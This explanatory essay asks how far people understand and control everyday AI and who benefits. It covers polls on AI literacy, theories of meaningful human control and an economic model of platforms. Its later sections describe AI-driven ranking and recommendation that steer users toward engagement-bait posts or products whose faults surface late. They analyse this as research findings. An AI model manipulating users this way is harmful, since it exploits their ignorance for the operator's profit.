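# Public understanding and control of AI in everyday life, and who benefits

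## What does it mean to understand or control the AI in everyday life?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, rank, decide or write. Much of it works in the background. It ranks what people read, sets the prices they pay, scores their applications for credit, jobs and welfare, and answers their questions. These uses are all everyday AI, whether or not the people affected chose them. Most people cannot say how AI affects them or change what it does, and some researchers and campaigners conclude that such a world is unlikely to benefit more than a small number of people. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the meanings of "understand", "control" and "benefit", which people use loosely.

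### Five systems in one day

Take a woman looking for work in the autumn of 2025. Over breakfast she opens X (formerly Twitter) and reads a feed that a ranking algorithm put together for her. She orders groceries through Instacart, a delivery app, at prices that may differ from her neighbour's. In the afternoon she records a video interview for a job, and software scores it before anyone watches it. She applies for a credit card, and the bank looks up her credit score, which estimates how likely she is to repay. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether the card's interest rate is bad.

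She chose the chatbot, but she only partly chose the feed. She chose X, which has let users switch to a chronological feed, but the ranked feed is the default. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of its American participants were using the ranked feed when the study began. She also chose the grocery app, but not the price test running inside it. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities put the same items from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time, and almost three quarters of the items came up at more than one price. The study does not show that anything about a particular shopper set her price, so "personalised" may be too strong a word. The employer and the bank applied the job screen and the credit score to her, and she could avoid them only by giving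 up the job or the card.

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a campaigning report from June 2025, argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". The slogan describes job screening and credit scoring well, but it only partly fits social media feeds and grocery pricing, and it hardly fits chatbots at all.

### Four things a person may understand

A person may know that AI is in use, what it does to her, whose objective it serves, or how it works inside. An objective is the measurable quantity that the AI's builders set it to increase, such as clicks or repaid loans. A person can have some of this knowledge without the rest, and X's feed is a good example.

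Someone can understand how an AI system works without knowing how it affects people, or know its effects without understanding how it works. X published its source code in 2023. An engineer who read it that spring could have explained how the ranking worked, but could not have told from the code how it affected users' politics. That took an experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues ran a few months later. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, people moved to the ranked one ended up 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's President Zelensky than those kept on it. They also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news, a small but clear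 shift. X had no part in the study, and its design did not require knowing how the code worked.

Understanding a feed's objective is different from understanding its code or noticing its effects. In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, which ranks posts by predicting how likely a user is to like, reply to or share them. A user who has never seen any code can understand that this feed is built to get her to engage. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a learned model has replaced every hand-made feature and most of the rules of thumb. An engineer can therefore learn less from the code than in 2023, because numbers the model learned have replaced rules that people could read. The 2023 results may not hold for the new system either, since they measured an older ranking. Someone can also notice a feed's effect without suspecting AI, for example if she sees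 more angry political posts than last year and concludes that her friends have got angrier.

Publishing more information about an AI system helps less than one might hope. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a paper on the algorithm Canada uses to sort visa applications, says that disclosure "does not straightforwardly translate into understanding". People who face an opaque system share their experiences and use them to build informal models of it, which researchers call folk theories. A folk theory may describe the system's effects on people quite accurately but be badly wrong about how it works.

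### Who has control, and of what

Most writing about losing control of AI doesn't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and then reliably achieve them. On this view, control is mainly about getting what one wants and only secondarily about commanding things. The paper's example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. Control in this sense is also always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it.

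The switch on X's feed shows why the definition is useful. A user who turns the ranking off controls the setting. If her goal was to undo its influence on her opinions, she probably fails, because Gauthier and colleagues found no comparable change among people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one. This seems to be partly because the ranking leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after they switch.

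Chin and colleagues also say that control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Understanding matters mostly for sensing. For example, a shopper who cannot see that her neighbour pays less can't respond to the difference, even if she is free to shop elsewhere.

Three kinds of control matter for everyday AI, and they differ in who closes that loop.

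Individual control is a person's power to refuse, adjust, correct or appeal what an AI system does to them. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that users have little such control. The essay belongs to the republican tradition of political philosophy, which treats exposure to another's unchecked power as a loss of freedom in itself. Its example is a man shopping for a surprise present. He cannot stop the advertising algorithm from giving the surprise away on screen, so he browses anonymously, which lets him avoid the system but gives him no power over what it does.

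Regulators, courts, auditors or other representatives exercise delegated control on the public's behalf. The Instacart test is a small example. Finding the price differences required comparing many carts at once, which no single shopper could do. Groundwork Collaborative did it with Consumer Reports and the advocacy group More Perfect Union. Their report raised alarms, and Instacart said on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the program, according to the Associated Press article *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Most shoppers did not have to understand the test or do anything to get this result.

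Collective control is control that people exercise together, by voting, organising or deliberating. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the term more narrowly, for building collective decisions into the making of AI itself. At each stage of development, they identify a choice that affected people could have a say in: whether to build the system at all, what data to collect, what to do when the people labelling that data disagree, and what objective to train for. They note that a small number of decision-makers usually makes these choices centrally at present. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Where a choice is too technical for a general vote, they would let civil society groups or regulators stand in for the public, which brings collective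 control closer to delegated control.

### Meaningful human control

Arguments about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea, "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. It spread quickly among governments and scholars, who agreed that weapons should be under such control but could not say what it required.

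Much later work builds on the account in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They first observe that having a person present is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop and causes the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to do anything else. They then draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this decision process to include the machine, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

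The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the result. If the relevant facts or reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake shows how a system can fail this condition. It had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

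The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. An organisation may have people who meet each requirement but no one who meets both. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

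Suppose the bank turns the woman down because her credit file contains an unpaid loan that belongs to a stranger with the same name. A credit score that tracked the relevant reasons would rise once that loan was removed, and would not change if she merely moved to a poorer street. Like the wolf detector, a model that has learned to rely on postcodes is usually right but tracks the wrong thing. Whether it is the wrong thing depends on whose reasons count. The bank wants to lend to people who repay, and a postcode may be good enough for that purpose. The applicant wants the bank to judge her on her own conduct, so the score could track the bank's reasons but not hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human ones, and accept that people will disagree about which are relevant.

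An analyst at the credit bureau may know exactly how often the score is wrong but regard refusals as the bank's responsibility, while the loan officer takes full responsibility for refusals but believes the score is almost never wrong. In that case, nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Training the loan officer properly would fix this, but the applicant would be no better off, since she still could not see the score, correct it or appeal. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while the person it is used to judge has no individual control. It can also be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this with the example of a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack.

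Engineers cannot build much from two conditions this abstract, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties and tried them on an imaginary job screen. Their software scores recorded interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, having learned from videos of current employees and their performance ratings. It passes everyone above a threshold that the employer sets. Neither side receives an explanation, and candidates never see their scores. The four properties would require the following:

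- An explicit statement of where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can. For hiring, that means weighing the employer's wish to reduce discrimination against the candidate's interest in how she presents herself.
- Compatible pictures of the task among the people and the software. If "creativity" means one thing to the employer and another to the model, the scores are off from the start.
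- Responsibility no greater than a person's authority, and authority no greater than their ability. A manager with the final say who just signs off the software's list has authority on paper only.
- Links in both directions between human decisions and what the system does. People should know their responsibility when they decide, and anyone examining an outcome should readily find the decisions behind it.

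Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the last property requires more than tracing did in 2018. The job screen is an invented example, so it illustrates what the properties require but isn't evidence of how often real employers fall short.

A standing objection to "meaningful human control" is that people use the phrase to mean several things. Liu and Xu report that it still has no universally accepted definition, and Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) set out to clear up an ambiguity in the debate. "Meaningful" might restrict which people are fit to have control, or how good their control must be. "Control" might be over the training data, the outputs, or the decision to use AI at all. For everyday AI the most ambiguous word is probably "human", because the designer, the bank employee, the applicant and the government are all human, and a bank that promises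 human control may mean only its own control. Liu and Xu answer that the parties agree on the goal and disagree about the mechanism. That seems fair for weapons, where hardly anyone argues that the target should be in control, but it is less convincing for a credit score, where the applicant has a serious claim to some control.

### The claim as an argument

In these terms, the claim that everyday AI will benefit only a few runs like this:

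1. Most people do not understand how AI affects them.
2. Without that understanding they cannot control it, alone or through others.
3. The people who do control it will serve mainly themselves.
4. So few people will benefit.

Different writers make different steps of the argument. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's *AI needs to serve people, science, and society* gives a version of step 2, that if people do not understand how the machines operate, "we lose control over our destiny". Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* warns that unless the public becomes informed and engaged, a few entrepreneurs and engineers will decide how AI changes the world. For step 3, an extract in Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines* says the problem is objectives that suit whoever controls the algorithm and not the rest of society.

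Lawrence writes about how machines operate internally, whereas step 1 concerns their effects, and a public could be ignorant of one and fairly well informed about the other. Step 2 is also much stronger than the tracing condition, which requires only one person somewhere in the chain to understand the system. Under step 2, all three kinds of control require the public's own understanding, including the kind that a regulator exercises for people who have never heard of the system.

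The conclusion could mean that few people gain anything from AI, or that few people take most of the gain. Suppose AI creates £100 of new value among ten people. If one person takes all of it, nobody else gains. If one person takes £82 and the other nine get £2 each, everybody gains, but one person still has most of the value. Evidence that ordinary users save time or money would refute the first reading but not the second.

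Advocates move between claiming that few people gain anything from AI and claiming that a few people get most of the gains. Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) says an algorithm "will only benefit those whom the creator wants it to benefit". That sounds like the first claim, although a creator with customers to keep may want many people to benefit. AI Now Institute makes the second claim when it writes of firms placed to "capture the lion's share of the value", but elsewhere in the same report it makes the stronger claim that the benefits go to companies and not to workers or the public. Step 3 includes the word "mainly", so it leads more naturally to the claim that a few get most of the gains. To conclude that few gain anything, one must also assume that people who serve themselves leave nothing for anyone else.

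Both readings also need a baseline, because the woman with the grocery app may be better off than she would be with no app but worse off than if every shopper saw the same price.

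## How much do people understand, and can they be taught more?

The argument assumes that most people do not understand how AI affects them. Pollsters have collected plenty of evidence on public understanding of AI, but they mostly ask whether people feel they understand it, or test whether people know how a chatbot or a news feed works. They much less often test whether people know how AI affects them.

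### What people say they understand

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. About half of the respondents "don't feel they understand AI nor when or how it is used". Yet three in five said they could use it effectively, although only two in five had any training or education in it. People can feel able to use AI without understanding it because they can type to a chatbot in ordinary language and need no technical knowledge.

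Answers like these depend on what people take "AI" to mean. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. The common answers it describes do not include credit scores, job screens or news feeds. People who say they understand AI are therefore probably thinking of ChatGPT rather than the credit scores their banks check.

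People also overlook much of the AI they use, so they lack even the most basic understanding of it. According to iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (2025), a brief radio report on a Gallup-Telescope poll, 99% of Americans had used at least one product with AI in it during the previous week, and about two thirds did not realise it. These figures depend heavily on which products the pollsters count, but people can hardly be rating their understanding of systems they have not noticed.

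### What people know when someone tests them

The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the full dataset. The education scholar Punya Mishra analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 28% correctly said that a chatbot answering a question is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". 45% thought it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background wrote each answer.

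Random guessing among those four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% is barely better. But people were not guessing at random, because nearly half of them chose the same wrong answer. Their choice suggests that they picture a chatbot as a kind of search engine. That picture is partly right, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply, but they still compose the reply word by word and can misreport what they found.

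In the same poll, 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% believed that programmers wrote down rules for writing. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to correct such ideas, since 27% of regular users knew that a chatbot predicts words, about the same as in the whole sample.

For everyday purposes, it probably matters more whether people know that a chatbot can make things up. Only 51% of respondents knew this. The figure was 49% among chatbot users and 52% among non-users, a gap too small to mean much given the poll's 3.2-point margin of error. Mishra plausibly worries that people who think of a chatbot as a database will trust its answers too much, but his analysis does not compare how much people with different beliefs trusted the answers. A user can also learn to check a chatbot's claims without hearing about word prediction, much as the X user in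 the previous section could notice what her feed did without reading its code.

Some people also say that ChatGPT searches a database when they aren't offered that answer. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) asked 132 teachers to explain in their own words what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. About a fifth (21.5%) described it as mainly searching the internet or a database. The sample was small and 61% of the teachers came from one province, West Java, so the result is weak evidence about Indonesian teachers as a whole. But it suggests that the American result is not just due to the answer choices.

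In areas close to AI use, confidence is a poor guide to skill. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes a survey of 7,533 British adults that the UK communications regulator carried out in autumn 2025. While 89% felt confident online, only 72% felt confident about judging whether something was accurate. When Ofcom showed people a fake social media profile, those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to misjudge it, at 17%, despite being highly active online. Three in five people worldwide say they can use AI effectively. Ofcom's tests covered scams and fake profiles, not AI, but they are a reason to be cautious about that claim.

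### Do people know that software ranks their feeds?

Researchers have studied knowledge of social media feeds for longer. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes an early study in which 25 of 40 participants did not know that their news feed hid posts from them. Some reconsidered their relationships when they found out. In a 2018 Pew survey reported by Fortune (2018), 53% of American Facebook users said they did not have a good understanding of why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not, including 20% who said they did not understand it at all. Another 14% said they understood it very well.

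The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, tested people on how Facebook decides which news stories to show. In Finland 39% chose the right answer, and in France 19%. The Irish Times' *Less than a third understand how Facebook's algorithms work* reports that, of about 2,000 people in Ireland, 28% chose the right answer, "computer analysis of what stories might interest you", while 29% thought that editors or journalists decided, 10% thought the choice was random and a third did not know. Nieman Lab reports higher figures from American researchers, who found that 70.5% of Twitter users and 54% of other people knew that algorithms determine the news on Facebook. These results differ too much for any single figure to be quoted as the share of people who know about ranking.

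Most of these figures are several years old. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, summarises a 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers in which 42% of 3,351 people in five EU countries said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Some of them may still have known about the algorithms, since a person can be well aware that TikTok selects her videos and not think about it while she scrolls.

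Evidence on young people's understanding is mixed. MLex's *UK children increasingly rely on personalized feeds and AI, Ofcom research finds* (2026) reports that British children showed limited understanding of how personalized feeds and AI work. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, an interview study, found that many adolescents had a practical grasp of how their likes and viewing shaped what they saw next. Most had learned to steer their feeds, for example by not engaging with distressing posts or by pressing "not interested". These findings can both be true, because the teenagers knew roughly what the feed responds to, which is enough for some individual control even if they could not explain the software.

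Such control requires knowing what each button does. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that "Not interested" is meant to influence their recommendations, so they could not use it deliberately for that purpose. In the study's own results, people paid more attention to posts near the top of a feed, even though they might not consciously recognise rank as an influence. Teaching people that software ranks their feed might therefore not stop the ranking from influencing them.

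The evidence for the argument's premise is uneven. Many people do not know how AI systems work, and quite a few do not notice when they are using one. The evidence is much less clear on what they know about how these systems affect them. The teenagers show that some people learn about effects through use, but a rejected borrower cannot experiment with her credit score in the same way.

### Felt control and trust

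Most Americans feel they have little or no control over AI in their lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In the survey, 57% said they had not too much or no control over whether AI is part of their lives, 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used was 61%, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were not sure.

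These questions cover both systems that people can choose not to use, such as chatbots, and systems that they can't opt out of, such as credit scores. The distinction matters to people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that they are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. How much control people feel they have can also differ from how much they actually have. A person who has never heard of automated job screening may feel she has plenty of control, while a well-informed neighbour in the same position feels she has little.

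Many people want the government to act for them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. They may disagree about what "human control" means, since one person may want a human to approve each decision while another only wants someone to be able to switch the system off.

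Most Americans have little faith in the institutions that would have to control AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither political party could be trusted to handle AI well.

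Party loyalty shapes some of this distrust. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans without confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Such large, opposite shifts probably reflect who was in office more than anything people had learned about AI regulation.

Distrust of AI extends beyond the United States. Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% of people across their 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems, with more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought their country's existing rules were sufficient. Many people therefore want regulators to control AI on their behalf and doubt that they do so enough. Opinion polls cannot show whether those doubts are justified, because that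 depends on what regulators do.

### Why people who know less may want AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. Many people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI. In four opinion polls, roughly two thirds to three quarters of respondents also predicted that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more.

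Seven studies by Tully and colleagues suggested the opposite, that people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to using AI. AI literacy usually means knowing enough about AI to notice it, judge its output and act on that judgement. Tully and colleagues mainly measured knowledge, in most of the studies with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. They measured receptivity in several ways. In one study, 234 students read a sample of ChatGPT's writing and said how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. In another, 1,006 American adults, chosen to be representative of the country, said whether they would prefer a human or an AI system to do tasks such as planning a date or coming up with a funny story. In both studies, people with lower scores were more receptive.

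The researchers' explanation is that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who thinks that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be awed when software does it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and they reported more awe. In one study they also rated AI as less capable than people with higher scores did, and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, so a higher opinion of AI does not explain their receptiveness.

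The last study tested this explanation by varying the tasks. One group considered work that seems to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. The other considered work in the same fields that does not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less were again more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, but they were less receptive to it for the second.

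The link is also fairly weak. In the representative American sample, people who answered five more of the 25 questions correctly rated their preference for AI about half a point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale. In a study that asked 1,000 people general questions, such as whether AI products make life easier, people with two more correct answers out of 17 differed by less than a tenth of a point on average. Seeing AI as magical seems to account for only about 10% to 30% of the link in the representative sample, though magic and awe together accounted for much more of it in the study with the general questions.

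Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy but did not teach it, so their results cannot show that a person who learns about AI will want it less. In one study they controlled for some alternative explanations, including general knowledge and readiness to adopt new technology, but other differences between participants could still affect the results. They recommend testing the causal claim in trials of AI education.

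Gillespie and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that AI literacy goes with greater use and trust. But they asked people to rate their own literacy, and people who use AI a lot may rate themselves highly. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. In the first of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues found more enthusiasm in countries with less AI "talent", an index built from job titles, coursework and programming activity. That index reflects a country's specialists more than its public. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies reported higher literacy than people in advanced ones. How well informed a country's public appears therefore depends on whether researchers count programmers or ask ordinary people how much they know.

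If the link turns out to be causal, it complicates the case for teaching, because teaching might make people use AI less. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. They suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy promote "an aura of magic", but say this is not a call to exploit those people. Lower use would be good where people were relying on AI too readily, but they would also use it less where it helps them.

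### Do lessons help?

Short lessons can improve people's answers to questions about AI. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static teaching material on four topics, including fairness and how language models work. The interactive lessons significantly raised overall scores on three of the four. The static material also helped in some areas, and the better format varied by topic. The participants were mostly under 40 and tended to be well educated, so they may have been easier to teach than the people who know least.

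*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, as it is trained. Participants rated their own AI literacy immediately afterwards, so their answers don't show whether any effect lasted. They rated how far they agreed with a list of statements, including that they realise when AI is influencing their everyday decisions and that they can prevent it. The experiment on ranked feeds suggests that people are bad at judging either. A higher score might mean that someone has become better at resisting AI's influence, or only more confident that they can.

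Schools could spend far more time teaching people about AI than a single online lesson allows. In May 2025 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 22 competences in four areas: engaging with, creating with, managing and designing AI. The framework describes what pupils should learn, but it isn't evidence that they learn it. The OECD plans to assess the media and AI literacy of 15-year-olds in its 2029 PISA tests, which could eventually provide some evidence.

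The EU's main legal measure for teaching adults about AI has been Article 4 of its AI Act, which took effect in February 2025. As adopted, it requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others operating the systems for them, have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Both versions are aimed at the people who operate AI, such as a bank's loan officers, and not at the people it is used to assess, such as loan applicants.

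### Whose job is it to understand?

An objection to AI literacy programmes is that they shift the burden from the people who build and use AI systems to the people affected by them. If a lender's model relies on an applicant's postcode, a course on credit scoring gives her more to worry about but no new power over the lender. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that calls for media literacy sometimes prompt eye-rolling, because people tend to propose more education for every complex social problem. Columbia Journalism Review adds that platforms must be transparent about their algorithms before the public can become literate in them.

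Defenders of literacy reply that people who know nothing are even worse off. The Reuters Institute says that people who know more about the news media do seem to navigate them differently, although this is a correlation and they may differ in other ways. reframe[Tech], a German technology-policy project, argues that people who know nothing about a subject can only trust it blindly or mistrust it by instinct. Tully and colleagues' results suggest that people who know little about AI can be both more frightened of it and more willing to use it. Either way, people who know little are poorly placed to decide when to rely on AI.

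reframe[Tech] also argues that citizens need a basic understanding of algorithms to take part in public life, and this is probably the better defence of literacy. It makes understanding a means to collective control, and not just a way for each person to look after herself. Voters do not need to know how a credit model works to demand a right of appeal, but they do need to know that such models exist and that someone chose what they measure. According to Grzymek and Puntschuh, who drew on an earlier representative survey, nearly half of Europe's population did not know what algorithms are.

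The objection therefore applies most strongly to using literacy in place of other protections. How much a lesson helps someone depends on whether she can act on it. Someone who learns that a chatbot invents facts can check its next answer, and a YouTube user who learns what "Not interested" does can press it. The woman whose bank turned her down needs a way to see and correct her file, which has to come from the bank or the law rather than from teaching.

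## When do companies gain from what their users do not understand?

The argument's third step is that the people who control AI will serve mainly themselves. A company that knows more than its customers can use that knowledge against them, but it can also make money by finding them things they like. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of an online shop to work out when the gap harms customers. In the model, this depends mainly on how long a bad product can go on looking good.

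### A shop that can spot glossy products

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad, and she can find out which only by buying it. Only bad products produce bad news, such as a fault or an unexpected fee. The news comes sooner or later, and after that she won't pay anything for the product. Some bad products are also "glossy", meaning that something about them delays the bad news. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions credit cards and subscriptions whose costs come late.

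Gloss wears off at a rate ρ (rho), so it lasts 1/ρ on average. Once a bad product has no gloss, bad news about it arrives at a rate γ (gamma), which takes another 1/γ on average. Suppose that γ is 1 a month and that the user keeps buying. She finds out about an ordinary bad product after one month on average, but a glossy one takes her 1/ρ + 1/γ:

| Bad product | Average time until she finds out | Chance she still doesn't know after six months |
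|---|---|---|
| Never glossy | 1 month | 0.2% |
| Glossy, ρ = 2 | 1.5 months | 0.5% |
| Glossy, ρ = 0.1 | 11 months | 61% |

Before AI, neither the platform nor the user can tell which products are glossy. The platform offers whichever product she thinks is best, and moves on to the next when bad news arrives. With AI, the platform can learn from how similar customers behaved which products are glossy for someone like her. She knows that glossy products exist, and she reasons correctly from her own experience. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform can now identify glossy products, so she draws no conclusions from what it chooses to show her.

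### Helping or manipulating

In this model, only bad products are glossy, so a platform that can tell a product is glossy knows it is bad. The platform may then keep the product away from the user, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect, or steer her toward it, which they call the manipulation effect.

Suppose a good product is worth £1 a month to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks any product is as likely to be good as bad, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The platform charges the most she will pay, which is 50p. Before AI, she breaks even on average, because half of the products she tries are good.

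If the platform uses AI to leave out the glossy products, two thirds of the rest are good. She still pays 50p, but for something worth 67p on average. She gains from not knowing about the screening, because a user who knew would be willing to pay 67p and the platform would charge it.

If the platform steers her to a glossy product instead, she pays 50p for something worthless. The price then goes up, because each month without bad news makes her more confident that the product is good. With ρ at 0.1, after six such months she puts the chance at 77%, so the platform can charge her 77p. Her sums are correct, but she doesn't know that the platform picked this product because its faults would take so long to show.

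Which products the platform promotes depends on how long gloss lasts. When it fades fast, the user soon finds out and the platform can't profit from a glossy product for long, so it does better by steering her towards products that may keep selling. In this case, both gain from AI. When gloss lasts, the platform makes more by pushing glossy products. Its profits rise, but the user ends up worse off than before AI, and she loses more than the platform gains.

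In that second case, a wider range of products makes her worse off, although more choice normally helps a shopper. Each extra product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one that she thinks fairly well of. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds when the platform already has enough products to choose from and the user has little idea which are good.

In the model, the number of months at which help turns into manipulation depends partly on how much the platform values future profits, because a platform that plans years ahead has more reason to sell things people will still want then. Eleven months may therefore be long enough for help to turn into manipulation at one company but not at another.

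### What would protect the user

The user loses in this model only because she doesn't know what the platform knows. If she realised that it could spot glossy products, she would ask why it was showing her this one. In one outcome that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, she treats any offer other than the product she already thinks best as a sign of manipulation. The platform then can't use what it has learned at all, so she also loses the benefit of its screening.

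She doesn't need to know how the algorithm works, only to have heard that the site promotes whatever people are slow to return. The understanding that the argument's second step requires may therefore be easier to acquire than it sounds. But Acemoglu and colleagues think it is unclear whether telling users about manipulation would change their behaviour much. Users can't work out which product to avoid from a general warning that companies know a lot about their customers.

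The model also leaves out some things that could protect users, since it has only one platform and every user is equally naive. Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim to have found the manipulation in real markets, and they call for research to document and measure it.

### Are targeted ads glossy?

The closest test comes from online advertising. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (2022) compared targeted ads with search results for similar products. The ads were more likely to come from lower-quality vendors and had higher prices for identical products. Jiang, in *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, summarises a further study with 493 participants and 2,370 products. F-rated vendors were significantly more common among the ads than the search results, and prices in the ads were 25% higher on average.

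The manipulation effect would explain the worse vendors and higher prices. But the same study found that targeted ads left people better off than ads for randomly picked products, though worse off than searching for themselves. Participants found the targeted products more relevant and were more inclined to buy them, but mainly because they had already searched for those products. It is therefore doubtful that the ads saved them much effort.

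The comparisons cover vendors, prices and people's intentions to buy. They don't show how long a bad purchase keeps looking good, which the model depends on.

### Posts that people react to but do not want

Social media companies don't charge for their feeds but sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their ranking algorithms treat a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. A post that provokes users into replying could therefore rank highly even if they wish they had never seen it.

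Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether people want the posts that Twitter (now X) ranks highest for them. In February 2023 they collected the ten highest-ranked posts for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one.

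Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The ranked political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore seems to have helped users a little overall, but its choice of political posts served Twitter more than users.

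This looks more like temptation than the mechanism in the model, though. Nothing had hidden the fault from the users, who could say straight away that they did not want those posts. Similarly, someone can finish a bag of crisps she would rather not have opened. Acemoglu and colleagues treat temptation as a separate way for companies to exploit what they know about people, and being aware of it may not protect people much.

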